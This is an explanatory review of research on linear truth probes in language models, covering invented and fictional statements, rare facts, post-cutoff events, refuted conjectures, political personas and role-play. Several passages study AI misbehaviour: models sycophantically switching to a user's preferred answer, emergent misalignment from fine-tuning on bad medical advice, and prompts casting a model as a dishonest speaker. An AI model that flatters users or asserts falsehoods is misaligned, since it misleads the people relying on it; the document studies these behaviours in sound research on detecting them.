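In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." To make the place names, a program split real ones into groups of three letters and recombined the groups according to how often one followed another. The researchers then removed any name that appeared in a geographical database or resembled a real place in a web search, which left 219 of 500 city names and 138 of 250 country names. They made statements about invented drugs and English nouns in a similar way.

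The probes could also abstain, using a method called conformal prediction. It uses labeled statements held back from training to find which scores are normal for each label, so that the correct label is accepted at least 90% of the time. The probe abstains if a new score fits both labels or neither. On Llama 3 8B, a difference-in-means probe still labeled most statements about invented cities as true or false. The 90% guarantee covers only statements similar to the ones held back, so it did not apply to statements about invented cities.

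Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. It examines every token instead of only the last one. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The table gives averages over 16 models.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on word meanings |
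|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word meanings | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. Their probe clearly detects something that carries over between subjects, but it may be the unfamiliarity of the names, because in all three datasets every "neither" statement contains invented words and the other statements contain real ones. The examples in the table below would test whether the probe responds to unfamiliar names or to unanswerable questions.

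| | The model can decide | The model can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | Paris is in France | The number of people in Paris at noon on 3 May 1950 was even |
| Invented names | If Staakess is in Soldovadago, then Soldovadago contains Staakess | Staakess is in Soldovadago |

A probe for missing evidence should pick out the right-hand column, while a probe for strange names would pick out the bottom row.

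The label "neither" is also debatable for the invented statements. Bertrand Russell held that a sentence about a nonexistent city is false because it claims, in part, that the city exists. P. F. Strawson held that such a sentence is neither true nor false. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked models directly, with "neither" among the options, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often by their labels. Some of those answers might be reasonable if the model recognized the names as made up. A statement about the result of an unreported election, however, is either true or false, even though the model can't tell which.

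#### Invented and fictional statements

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares invented names with names from fiction. Bikini Bottom, the fictional home of SpongeBob SquarePants, probably appears often in training data. The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, relabeled one group of the other statements as "true", and trained it again. They then counted how many of the probe's judgments changed. As a control, they relabeled random numbers with statistics similar to those of real activations.

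| Relabeled as "true" | Cities | Drugs | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Random numbers | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The 9.0% is calculated from the published counts, but the paper reports 8.2%. For word meanings, relabeling the invented statements caused the probe to stop classifying 3,233 of 6,915 statements as true.

Dies and colleagues conclude that a model's familiarity with content keeps its truth representation stable. Their measurements also suggest a geometric explanation. On one measure of distance, true and false city statements were 0.40 apart, the invented statements were 0.58 from the true ones, and the fictional statements were 2.28 from them. Adding a group to the "true" class is more likely to move the boundary through the real statements when the group is close to them.

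Group size probably mattered too. After relabeling, invented statements made up 59% of the "true" class for word meanings, compared with 39% for cities and 25% for drugs. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the probe changed more judgments about drugs than about cities. But it makes the 40.6% weak evidence that models represent the truth about word meanings less stably.

A statement about a real event after the training cutoff would probably resemble the invented statements more than the fictional ones, because it has an ordinary factual form but unfamiliar content. If so, a probe trained only on familiar facts can easily misclassify it as a statement the model represents as true or false.

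### Rare facts and unfamiliar wording

Facts that appear only rarely in the training data fall between familiar facts and absent ones. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on trivia questions to detect whether a model's own answer was correct. In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, another question set, but only 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which includes many obscure people and things. Part of the drop may be a labeling problem, because the models often asked for clarification on PopQA and the researchers' automatic matching counted those requests as wrong answers.

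Bhandari and colleagues also tested how much of an activation the probes needed. When they reduced Gemma-2-2b's activations to the 16 directions that captured most of their variation, the probe kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance on trivia and HaluEval. On PopQA, it was indistinguishable from guessing with 16 directions but kept its full advantage with 256. The information about PopQA's obscure facts seems to lie partly in directions that capture less of the variation, which a probe with a single direction could easily miss.

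Probes can also perform worse on familiar facts if the wording is unusual. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They added typos and punctuation, rearranged clauses in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also trained new probes on the altered text, so that the old probes' reliance on the original format could not alone explain a drop in performance.

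To measure how unusual a statement was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, statements with low perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were common in that data.

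On simple statements in their original wording, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and it fell about as fast on questions the model could answer correctly in a normal test. The decline was steepest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama (slope −1.53) and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B (−0.07). Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but an ordinary standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so only their order is safe to use.

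Haller and colleagues conclude that how well a model can tell true from false depends on how closely a statement resembles the model's training data. Changing the word order should have mattered less if models had stored the facts independently of their wording. But some of the changes to the statements could have removed information, since a typo may make a city's name unrecognizable and a machine translation may be wrong. Subjects with more familiar wording were not reliably more robust, which is evidence against simple memorization of the sentences. Negation did not reduce performance once the probe was trained on negated sentences too, which suggests that the probe caused the failures on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

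A failure on a novel fact could come from the fact's novelty or from unusual wording. To tell these apart, researchers can test new facts in familiar sentence patterns, and can compare unusually worded new facts with old facts worded just as unusually.

### Tests built from later events

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts from after a model's training as a more natural alternative to invented names, though such facts are harder to use than they appear. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on invented later events, but this gives the model evidence for them.

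The answers may have leaked into the training data. A developer may train a model further on recent text, and a web page with an old date may include later edits. If the training data are public, as with OLMo, researchers can search them, although exact-phrase searches will miss paraphrases. They can also run the same statements through versions of a model with different cutoffs. Scores for true statements should rise only in versions trained after the events.

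Even without a leak, a model can often predict what happened. Suppose favorites win 70% of a set of two-candidate elections. A probe that gives the favorite a higher score will pick the winner in about 70% of them, even if the model has no information about the results. The table shows how different probes would treat the true statement about who won.

| What the score reflects | Score if the favorite won | Score if the underdog won | Average Brier score |
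|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible forecast | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Certainty that the favorite won | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| No information | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Leaked results | 0.99 | 0.99 | less than 0.01 |

If the results haven't leaked, the best a probe can do is match a sensible forecast. That forecast may differ from 0.5, since general knowledge can make one outcome more likely than another. The most useful events are those where the true outcome looked less plausible than the false one, because only a probe with access to the results would score them correctly. Researchers can find such events in forecasts published before the events took place.

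The length or style of test statements can also reveal their labels. Bhandari and colleagues avoid this by adding "True" or "False" to the end of each answer and training the probe to detect whether the added word is right. Every kind of answer appears equally often with the right and the wrong word, so no feature of the answer alone predicts the label. In Gemma-2-2b, a probe with ordinary labels fell from 0.77 on trivia to 0.54 on PopQA, while the probe with balanced labels fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the two probes read different tokens. Even with balanced labels, a probe may be detecting how confident the model is in its answer.

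Another useful control is a model with random weights. On statements about animals, Bao and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 after they randomized its weights. If a probe did well on later events in a randomized model, its performance would have to come from the wording of the statements.

### Conjectures that experts got wrong

Arithmetic provides endless facts that no human has ever known. For example, probably nobody has multiplied 48,371 by 90,227. But anyone could work out the product, so testing a model on it can't distinguish truth from what a well-informed person would conclude. Mathematics provided two better test cases in 2026.

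In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and most specialists expected this claim, known as the unit distance conjecture, to be true. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

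The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For example, the map (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes the map (x, y) → (x + y², y). The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Experts had been less united on this conjecture than on the unit distance conjecture. Arno van den Essen, a specialist on the problem, had reported suspicions that the Jacobian conjecture failed for large numbers of variables, though without compelling evidence. The unit distance conjecture is therefore the clearer test of whether a probe follows expert opinion.

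Researchers could run this test on any open model whose training ended before May 2026, including every model studied by Poulis and colleagues or by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. The researchers would train a probe on ordinary statements and established theorems, freeze it, and then use it to score each conjecture and its negation. Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. If they are right, the unit distance conjecture should get a high score.

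A high score would show that the probe can be wrong where experts were wrong, but the probe could still be faithful to the model if the model also answers that the conjecture is probably true. A score near the middle would fit a model that treats the question as open. A low score would be correct, but it might only mean that the probe gives low scores to everything unproved. To check for this, researchers should include conjectures that experts expected to be true and that mathematicians later proved.

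The Jacobian conjecture provides a useful control because sentences stating it for one, two and three dimensions differ by a single word but have different statuses. It is easy to prove in one dimension. The counterexample shows that it is false in three dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open.

Two refuted conjectures are too few for a firm result, because random classification would get both right a quarter of the time. With five conjectures, the chance would be about 3%. Researchers would need to collect more conjectures with unexpected outcomes.

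The Jacobian counterexample also allows a second stage. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Researchers could put the map in the prompt and have the model calculate its determinant and check that it sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. They would use the probe to score the conjecture before and after. If the model correctly concluded that the conjecture was false but the score stayed high, the probe would be following something other than the model's conclusion.

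## Controversial facts and widely believed claims

Researchers can judge whether a probe scored a disputed claim correctly only if they know whether the claim is true. The table separates disputes where they know this from those where they don't.

| What people dispute | Example | Known truth value | What researchers can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that the evidence settles | Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming | Yes | Accuracy |
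| A claim that divides experts | A $20 minimum wage would reduce teenage employment in Ohio | Not yet | Coherence, stability, and accuracy once the dispute ends |
| A judgment of value | Abortion is morally acceptable | None that both sides accept | How the score depends on the values in the context |

Many political statements mix factual claims with value judgments. "Immigration is bad for the country" combines claims about wages and crime with a judgment about what is good for a country, so researchers should separate these parts before scoring them.

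### Labels for truth and labels for belief

Even for settled claims, a complete test needs two labels per statement, one for whether it is true and one for whether people believe it. Existing datasets usually have only one, and it doesn't always record truth.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes CommonClaim as 20,000 sentences written by GPT-3 and labeled true, false or neither according to human common knowledge. Marks and Tegmark kept the "true" and "false" sentences and balanced them, which left 4,450. "True" still means that common knowledge supports the sentence, so a probe for common belief would have an advantage. Dropping the "neither" sentences also removed any truths that common knowledge doesn't cover, which would help most in distinguishing truth from common belief. One sentence labeled true, "Bananas are believed to be one of the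 oldest fruits in the world," reports a belief, so it could be true even if bananas were a recent crop.

Other labels record whether a statement agrees with a reference work. For FEVER, a set of 185,445 statements, annotators altered sentences from Wikipedia and then judged whether the evidence supported or refuted each altered sentence (*In Crowd Veritas*, 2025).

Public ratings could supply the missing belief label. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses 4,407 statements, including 668 from political campaign emails, each rated by about 23 people in the United States. That many raters can identify a large majority but not a close split. If half the population agreed with a statement, the share agreeing among 23 random raters would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/23), or about 10 percentage points. Researchers would also have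 to record each rater's party, since opinion can be evenly split overall even when members of each party nearly all agree with one another.

### A character's answer and the truth

Researchers can also create the disagreement by training a model to play a character who gets things wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. When checking addition, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob goes by whether the second contains a word such as "not". They used 12 datasets and eight base models to produce 96 quirky models.

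A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn the correct answer or the answer that the model is about to give, which is the same ambiguity as in Jayabahu's game. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested the probes on Bob's prompts. In the middle layers, the probes usually followed the truth, while in later layers their behavior was less predictable. The main measure was

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

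The ceiling comes from a probe for the correct answer in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe for Bob's answer in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, or an AUROC of about 0.79, where the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87.

To make Bob's addition mistakes, a model has to work out the correct sum before it can raise the first digit. It doesn't need the correct answer to follow Bob's rule about the word "not", but the same method recovered 86% of the gap on those questions, compared with 81% on addition. The correct answer therefore stayed readable even when the model didn't need it. However, these models had also been fine-tuned to give the correct answer as Alice, which may have kept it available.

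#### Falsehoods that people once believed

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, replaced Bob's arbitrary errors with the beliefs of earlier periods. They used 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each, they had an AI model write 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They also collected true statements that the person would have believed and true statements that the person would have rejected, so their data contain all four groups of a complete test, with the character's view as the rival property.

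The study trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's datasets and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B in several conditions. The model received a prompt describing the character, 32 questions and answers giving facts about the character's life, or fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The table combines the study's published averages and shifts at layer 30. The study doesn't name the layer for some of the scores without a character, so the table includes them on the assumption that they also come from layer 30. The scores are raw sums, before the sigmoid function.

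| Condition | True, accepted | True, rejected | False, accepted | False, rejected | Truth effect | Effect of the character's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No character | 0.41 | 0.17 | −1.10 | −0.97 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Prompt | −1.20 | −0.99 | −2.01 | −2.85 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Facts about the character | −1.43 | −1.33 | −1.60 | −2.35 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.59 | −0.51 | −1.17 | −2.64 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

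When the model wasn't playing a character, falsehoods that people once believed scored slightly lower than other falsehoods, so their past popularity didn't raise their scores. Role-play lowered every score, but it lowered the era's false beliefs the least, which left them above the other falsehoods. In all three role-play conditions, these beliefs still scored below the truths that the character would have rejected. A gap between believed and rejected falsehoods is therefore weak evidence that the model has come to treat the believed ones as true. To interpret the gap, researchers also need the scores for true statements and the scores without role-play.

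It is less clear why role-play spares the era's beliefs. If the probe measured a simple mixture of truth and the character's view, true statements that the character accepts should also have scored higher than those the character rejects, but they didn't. That comparison is rougher, though, because Sturgeon and colleagues didn't match the true statements by topic. False statements that suit the role may instead score higher because they are less surprising in context. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood, and one of their controls also suggests this. In Llama, facts about the character produced a gap of 0.88, facts about other historical characters produced one of 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts about subjects such as Antarctica produced one of 0.33. More than a third of the effect therefore appeared with text unrelated to any character.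 In Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a gap.

#### Deeper training

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested two stronger kinds of training. Open Character Training distills a written description of a character's worldview into the model, then fine-tunes the model on the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. To compare the methods, they scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert false claims, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

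| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift toward "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The order is more reliable than the distances. The bottom row shows the shift for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the other rows concern the era's beliefs. Elsewhere, the paper also reports 0.12 as the gap between the two kinds of falsehood, which is a different measure from a shift. For all three, Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on the fine-tuned model, because training can rotate the truth direction.

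If deeper training changes what a model takes to be true, a faithful probe should detect the change. There is some evidence that this probe did. Among the characters' false beliefs, the model defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of claims with scores one standard deviation above. The relationship was modest but held for 14 of the 15 characters.

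### Political slant

Most studies of politics in language models have examined the models' output. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews this work, which has mostly found left-leaning positions, although some models lean left on one topic and right on another.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truthfulness could produce a political slant. They trained reward models, which score text and help developers train other models, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four factual datasets, including FEVER, and three model sizes, after removing the little political content they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements had the higher average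 in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The direction depended on the topic. Adding up the terms of their regression gives left-leaning statements about labor unions a score 0.23 higher than right-leaning ones, and right-leaning statements about the death penalty a score 0.15 higher than left-leaning ones. Classifiers that used only short word sequences showed a similar slant for one dataset but not for the other three, so style probably isn't the main cause. Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause.

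A truth score can be accurate and still differ on average between claims that the left accepts and claims that the right accepts. Suppose that, among the settled claims in a collection, 80% of those the left accepts are true, compared with 20% of those the right accepts. A perfect truth score would then average 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. To detect slant, researchers have to compare claims from the two groups that have the same truth value. Fulay and colleagues couldn't do this because many of their statements express policies or values and have no truth label.

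A probe's score can also change with the political identity that a prompt assigns to the model. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on part of a set of 9,192 uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles, without giving the model a persona. They then applied the probes to 360 controversial statements about subjects such as climate change and the 2020 US election. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was given either no instructions or one sentence telling it to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

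For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the ordinary linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona and 98% with the liberal persona. With the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for this probe and two others of different design. Claims that conservatives tend to endorse scored higher with the conservative persona than with the liberal one, though many were still classified as "untrue". Accuracy on ordinary facts remained high with both personas, except that one probe fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative persona. Testing a probe on ordinary facts with several personas would therefore have revealed little of this dependence on the persona.

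This seems to conflict with the small shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the end of the whole prompt, just before the model answers. A probe at that later position may detect whether the model is about to agree with the statement. Kozlowski and colleagues report that persona effects were largest there, and that averaging over the prompt roughly halved the changes in how the model related other concepts to one another. The teams also used different claims and models of different sizes, so researchers would need to score the same political claims at both positions to test this explanation directly.

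The 360 statements are not labeled as true or false, only by which side a language model predicted would endorse them. The study therefore shows that scores for disputed claims are unstable, but it does not show how often those scores are wrong.

### When truth conflicts with what the user expects

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far a probe carries over from one kind of truth to another. They used five kinds:

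- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" on an action about which people generally agree.

In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one type of claim, such as definitions, empirical facts or fiction, worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Claims about fiction can be correct within a story without being true of the world, so the shared direction seems to mark whether a claim is correct in the relevant setting.

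The probes failed in two other situations, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the sycophancy test, the model first answered a science question on its own. It then saw the same question from a user who claimed to be an expert and named a preferred answer. Ying and colleagues counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, which happened on 8.5% of questions. They compared these lies with cases where the user preferred the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both sets of cases.

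These may not have been lies. A professor's opinion about physics is evidence, and the model switched more often when it had been less confident. If it had changed its view, a faithful truth probe should have marked the new answer as true, and a score near chance would be partly due to the labels. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, but a model can also be persuaded that a correct answer is wrong.

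In the expectation-inverted test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply was a true or a false statement. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. Their honesty label is therefore the reverse of factual truth, so the AUROCs for the two labels add up to 1. On their measure, a probe that tracked factual truth would have scored near 0 and one that tracked expectations near 1, but the actual score was 0.55. A probe trained on this test and tested on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.28, so it ranked false statements above true ones more often than not.

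Training a single probe on all the data restored high performance in every situation. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of truth fails to find it. But the combined probe had learned to score true statements higher in ordinary prompts and false statements higher when the model was playing a dishonest person, so it can't be tracking factual truth and is closer to tracking what an honest speaker would say in that situation. They also tested it only on new examples of situations it was trained on, and warn that it might still miss new kinds of deception.

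#### Comparing directions

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared pairs of directions with a measure that takes account of how the activations vary:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which measures how much each pair of activation values varies together. This similarity predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), much better than the ordinary cosine, which ignores Σ (R² = 0.56).

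The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, which makes the result less surprising. If probe B is nearly perfect on those statements, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's must also do well. The result still shows that the ordinary cosine can be misleading, since the directions for definitional and empirical truth were almost perpendicular even though one probe classified the other's statements nearly perfectly.

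This weakens one of Sturgeon and colleagues' arguments. They trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods that a character would believe from those the character would reject. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). They inferred that the truth probe wasn't just detecting what the character would endorse. Correlating the two probes' scores during role-play would be a better check.

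#### Base models, chat models and steering

The probes failed less severely on sycophancy in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalized large weights more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that further training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The data fit the first claim, but the second is a guess because they didn't test whether changing the geometry changes the behavior.

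They also steered Llama 8B with both general and specialized directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. The specialized directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average (about a 5% increase in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease), so both effects are small. The general direction may have done badly because it also captured sycophancy, which these questions didn't involve. The specialized direction for sycophancy did even worse.

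### The speaker's belief and the fact

A belief report can be true even when the belief is false. If a user sincerely says "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains," the report is true because the user does believe this, even though the claim about brains is false.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) examined whether language models can distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onward were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the false belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. For older models, the corresponding figures were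 38.6% and 15.5%.

The contrast suggests that the newer models could represent a false belief as a belief but responded differently when the user held it. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). When asked what fraction of the brain the user believes people use, ChatGPT explained that the 10% figure is a myth. This corrected the user without answering the question. Developers may have encouraged such responses by training models to reject misinformation.

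These tests measure output, but they suggest a similar test for probes. Researchers could write a prompt that states what Mary believes, then score "Mary believes that humans use only 10% of their brains" and the claim alone. A truth probe should give the statement about Mary a high score and the claim a low one. If both scores are low, the probe is responding to the claim within the statement. If both are high, it is detecting Mary's opinion, just as the unsupervised probes detected Alice's opinion of a movie instead of the review's.

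### Claims that experts dispute

When the evidence leaves a question open, researchers can still test whether a probe's scores are consistent. Suppose that it scores three claims about the $20 minimum wage:

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| It would reduce teenage employment by more than 1% | 0.40 |
| It would reduce teenage employment by more than 3% | 0.45 |
| It would reduce teenage employment by more than 5% | 0.30 |

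A fall of more than 3% is also a fall of more than 1%, so if the scores are probabilities, the score for the first claim can't be higher than the score for the second. Scoring the first claim higher is an error whatever the effect of the minimum wage turns out to be. Passing the test is weaker evidence about whether the scores represent truth, because a model that consistently followed one school of economics would pass too.

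Researchers can also change who the prompt says is making the claim or reading it. The score should stay the same unless the change supplies evidence about the claim. The speaker's being a labor economist is some evidence for it, but the reader's voting Republican isn't. Researchers could judge the size of an unwarranted shift by comparing it with the shift caused by adding a relevant study's results to the prompt. If the reader's party moves the score more than the study does, the score is a poor guide to the model's assessment of the evidence.

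Some disputes are eventually settled, so researchers can record scores in advance and check them later, provided that they keep the same model and probe. The resolution of the Jacobian conjecture, for example, couldn't have been in the training data of a model trained before 2026. A single outcome is weak evidence for or against a score of 0.7, since 30% of such claims should turn out false. Among 100 independent claims with that score, usually between about 61% and 79% should prove true. Disputes that end within a few years may be easier than those that last for decades, so good results on them might not carry over to the longer ones.

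### Disputes about values

Philosophers disagree about whether a judgment such as "Abortion is morally acceptable" can be true or false, so it may have no correct truth score. Moral realists hold that the sentence is true or false whatever anyone thinks, so a correct score exists, but researchers have no agreed way to find it. Relativists hold that its truth depends on a moral standard, so the correct score depends on whose standard applies. Traditional expressivists hold that the sentence expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. No score would then be correct, including 0.5, which represents uncertainty about whether the sentence is true or false.

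A linear probe returns a number for any statement, so it could label moral claims as confidently as the probe in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* labeled statements about invented cities. The good transfer between ethical and factual statements in Ying and colleagues' study doesn't settle the matter either, because their ethical labels follow general agreement. The result covers verdicts almost everyone shares, such as that it isn't wrong to tell a jury the truth.

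Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, then applied them to actions on which liberals and conservatives disagree. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% with the liberal persona and 67% to 97% with the conservative one, depending on the probe. A realist would conclude that at least one set of scores is badly wrong, while a relativist could accept both if acceptability is judged by each persona's own standard.

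Researchers can avoid taking sides by naming the moral standard in the sentence. "According to Catholic teaching, abortion is wrong" is true regardless of the speaker's values, so a liberal and a conservative should both agree with it. If the sentence's score still changed with the persona, differing moral standards would not explain the change.

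## Counterintuitive facts

Counterintuitive facts have settled truth values, so they avoid the main difficulty with disputed claims. But a statement of such a fact can be clearly labeled true or false only if it includes the conditions under which the fact holds. Many short versions of the best-known example, that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, leave those conditions out.

### Falling in a vacuum and in air

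The Earth pulls on an object of mass m with a force, its weight, of

F = GMm/r² = mg, with g = GM/r²

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass, and r is the distance from the Earth's center. Near the ground, g is about 9.8 meters per second squared. By Newton's second law, an object's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass. In a vacuum, weight is the only force, so

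a = F/m = mg/m = g

Gravity pulls ten times as hard on a ball with ten times the mass, but that ball also needs ten times the force to reach the same acceleration, so the mass cancels. Any object dropped from a height h therefore lands after √(2h/g) seconds, or 3.19 seconds from 50 meters.

Air adds an upward force, called drag:

D = ½ρCAv², so a = g − D/m

Here ρ is the density of the air, C depends on the object's shape, A is the area it presents to the air, and v is its speed. The drag does not depend on the object's mass, so the mass no longer cancels. At 10 meters per second, the drag is about 0.22 newtons on both a 4-kilogram iron ball and a 0.4-kilogram wooden ball, each 10 centimeters across. This reduces the iron ball's acceleration by 0.06 meters per second squared and the wooden ball's by 0.55.

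| | Iron ball | Wooden ball |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fall 50 meters in a vacuum | 3.19 s | 3.19 s |
| Time to fall 50 meters in air | 3.21 s | 3.34 s |
| Speed at which drag equals weight | 133 m/s | 42 m/s |

When the iron ball lands, the wooden one still has about 3.6 meters to fall. (The calculation uses C = 0.47, a common value for a sphere, and ignores the air's slight buoyancy.)

"Heavier objects fall faster" is a bad test item because its truth depends on which objects and conditions it refers to. It is false in a vacuum but true of equal-sized balls in air. As a rule about any two objects in air, it is false, since a parachutist is heavier than a coin but falls more slowly. If a probe gives the sentence a high score, the model may simply represent it as a claim about similar objects in air.

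### A matched set of statements

The table lists eight statements, each with its conditions. The first five concern the same iron and wooden balls, dropped together from 50 meters. "High" and "low" are the scores each kind of readout would give. Intuition means what people would expect without instruction, and popular belief means what most adults would say if asked. For text frequency, a score is high if texts assert the claim more often than they deny it, regardless of wording.

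| Statement | Truth | Popular belief | Intuition | Text frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a vacuum, the two balls land at the same time | high | low | low | high |
| In a vacuum, the iron ball lands first | low | high | high | low |
| In a vacuum, the iron ball does not land first | high | low | low | high |
| In air, the iron ball lands first | high | high | high | low |
| In air, the iron ball does not land first | low | low | low | high |
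| In air, a feather lands before a hammer | low | low | low | low |
| The Earth goes around the Sun | high | high | low | high |
| The Sun goes around the Earth | low | low | high | low |
| **AUROC for truth** | **1** | **0.63** | **0.38** | **0.75** |

The truth column is certain, but the other columns are guesses that researchers would have to replace with surveys and counts. The table includes the statements about the Earth and the Sun because popular belief and intuition probably agree on all the others. Schools have persuaded most people that the Earth moves, although it feels still. One negated statement is true and the other is false, so the word "not" doesn't predict the label.

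The two statements about the balls in air matter most for telling truth apart from text frequency, because without them a readout of text frequency would get a perfect score. Many books repeat the story that Galileo dropped two unequal weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa and that they landed together, but few mention the small difference that air makes.

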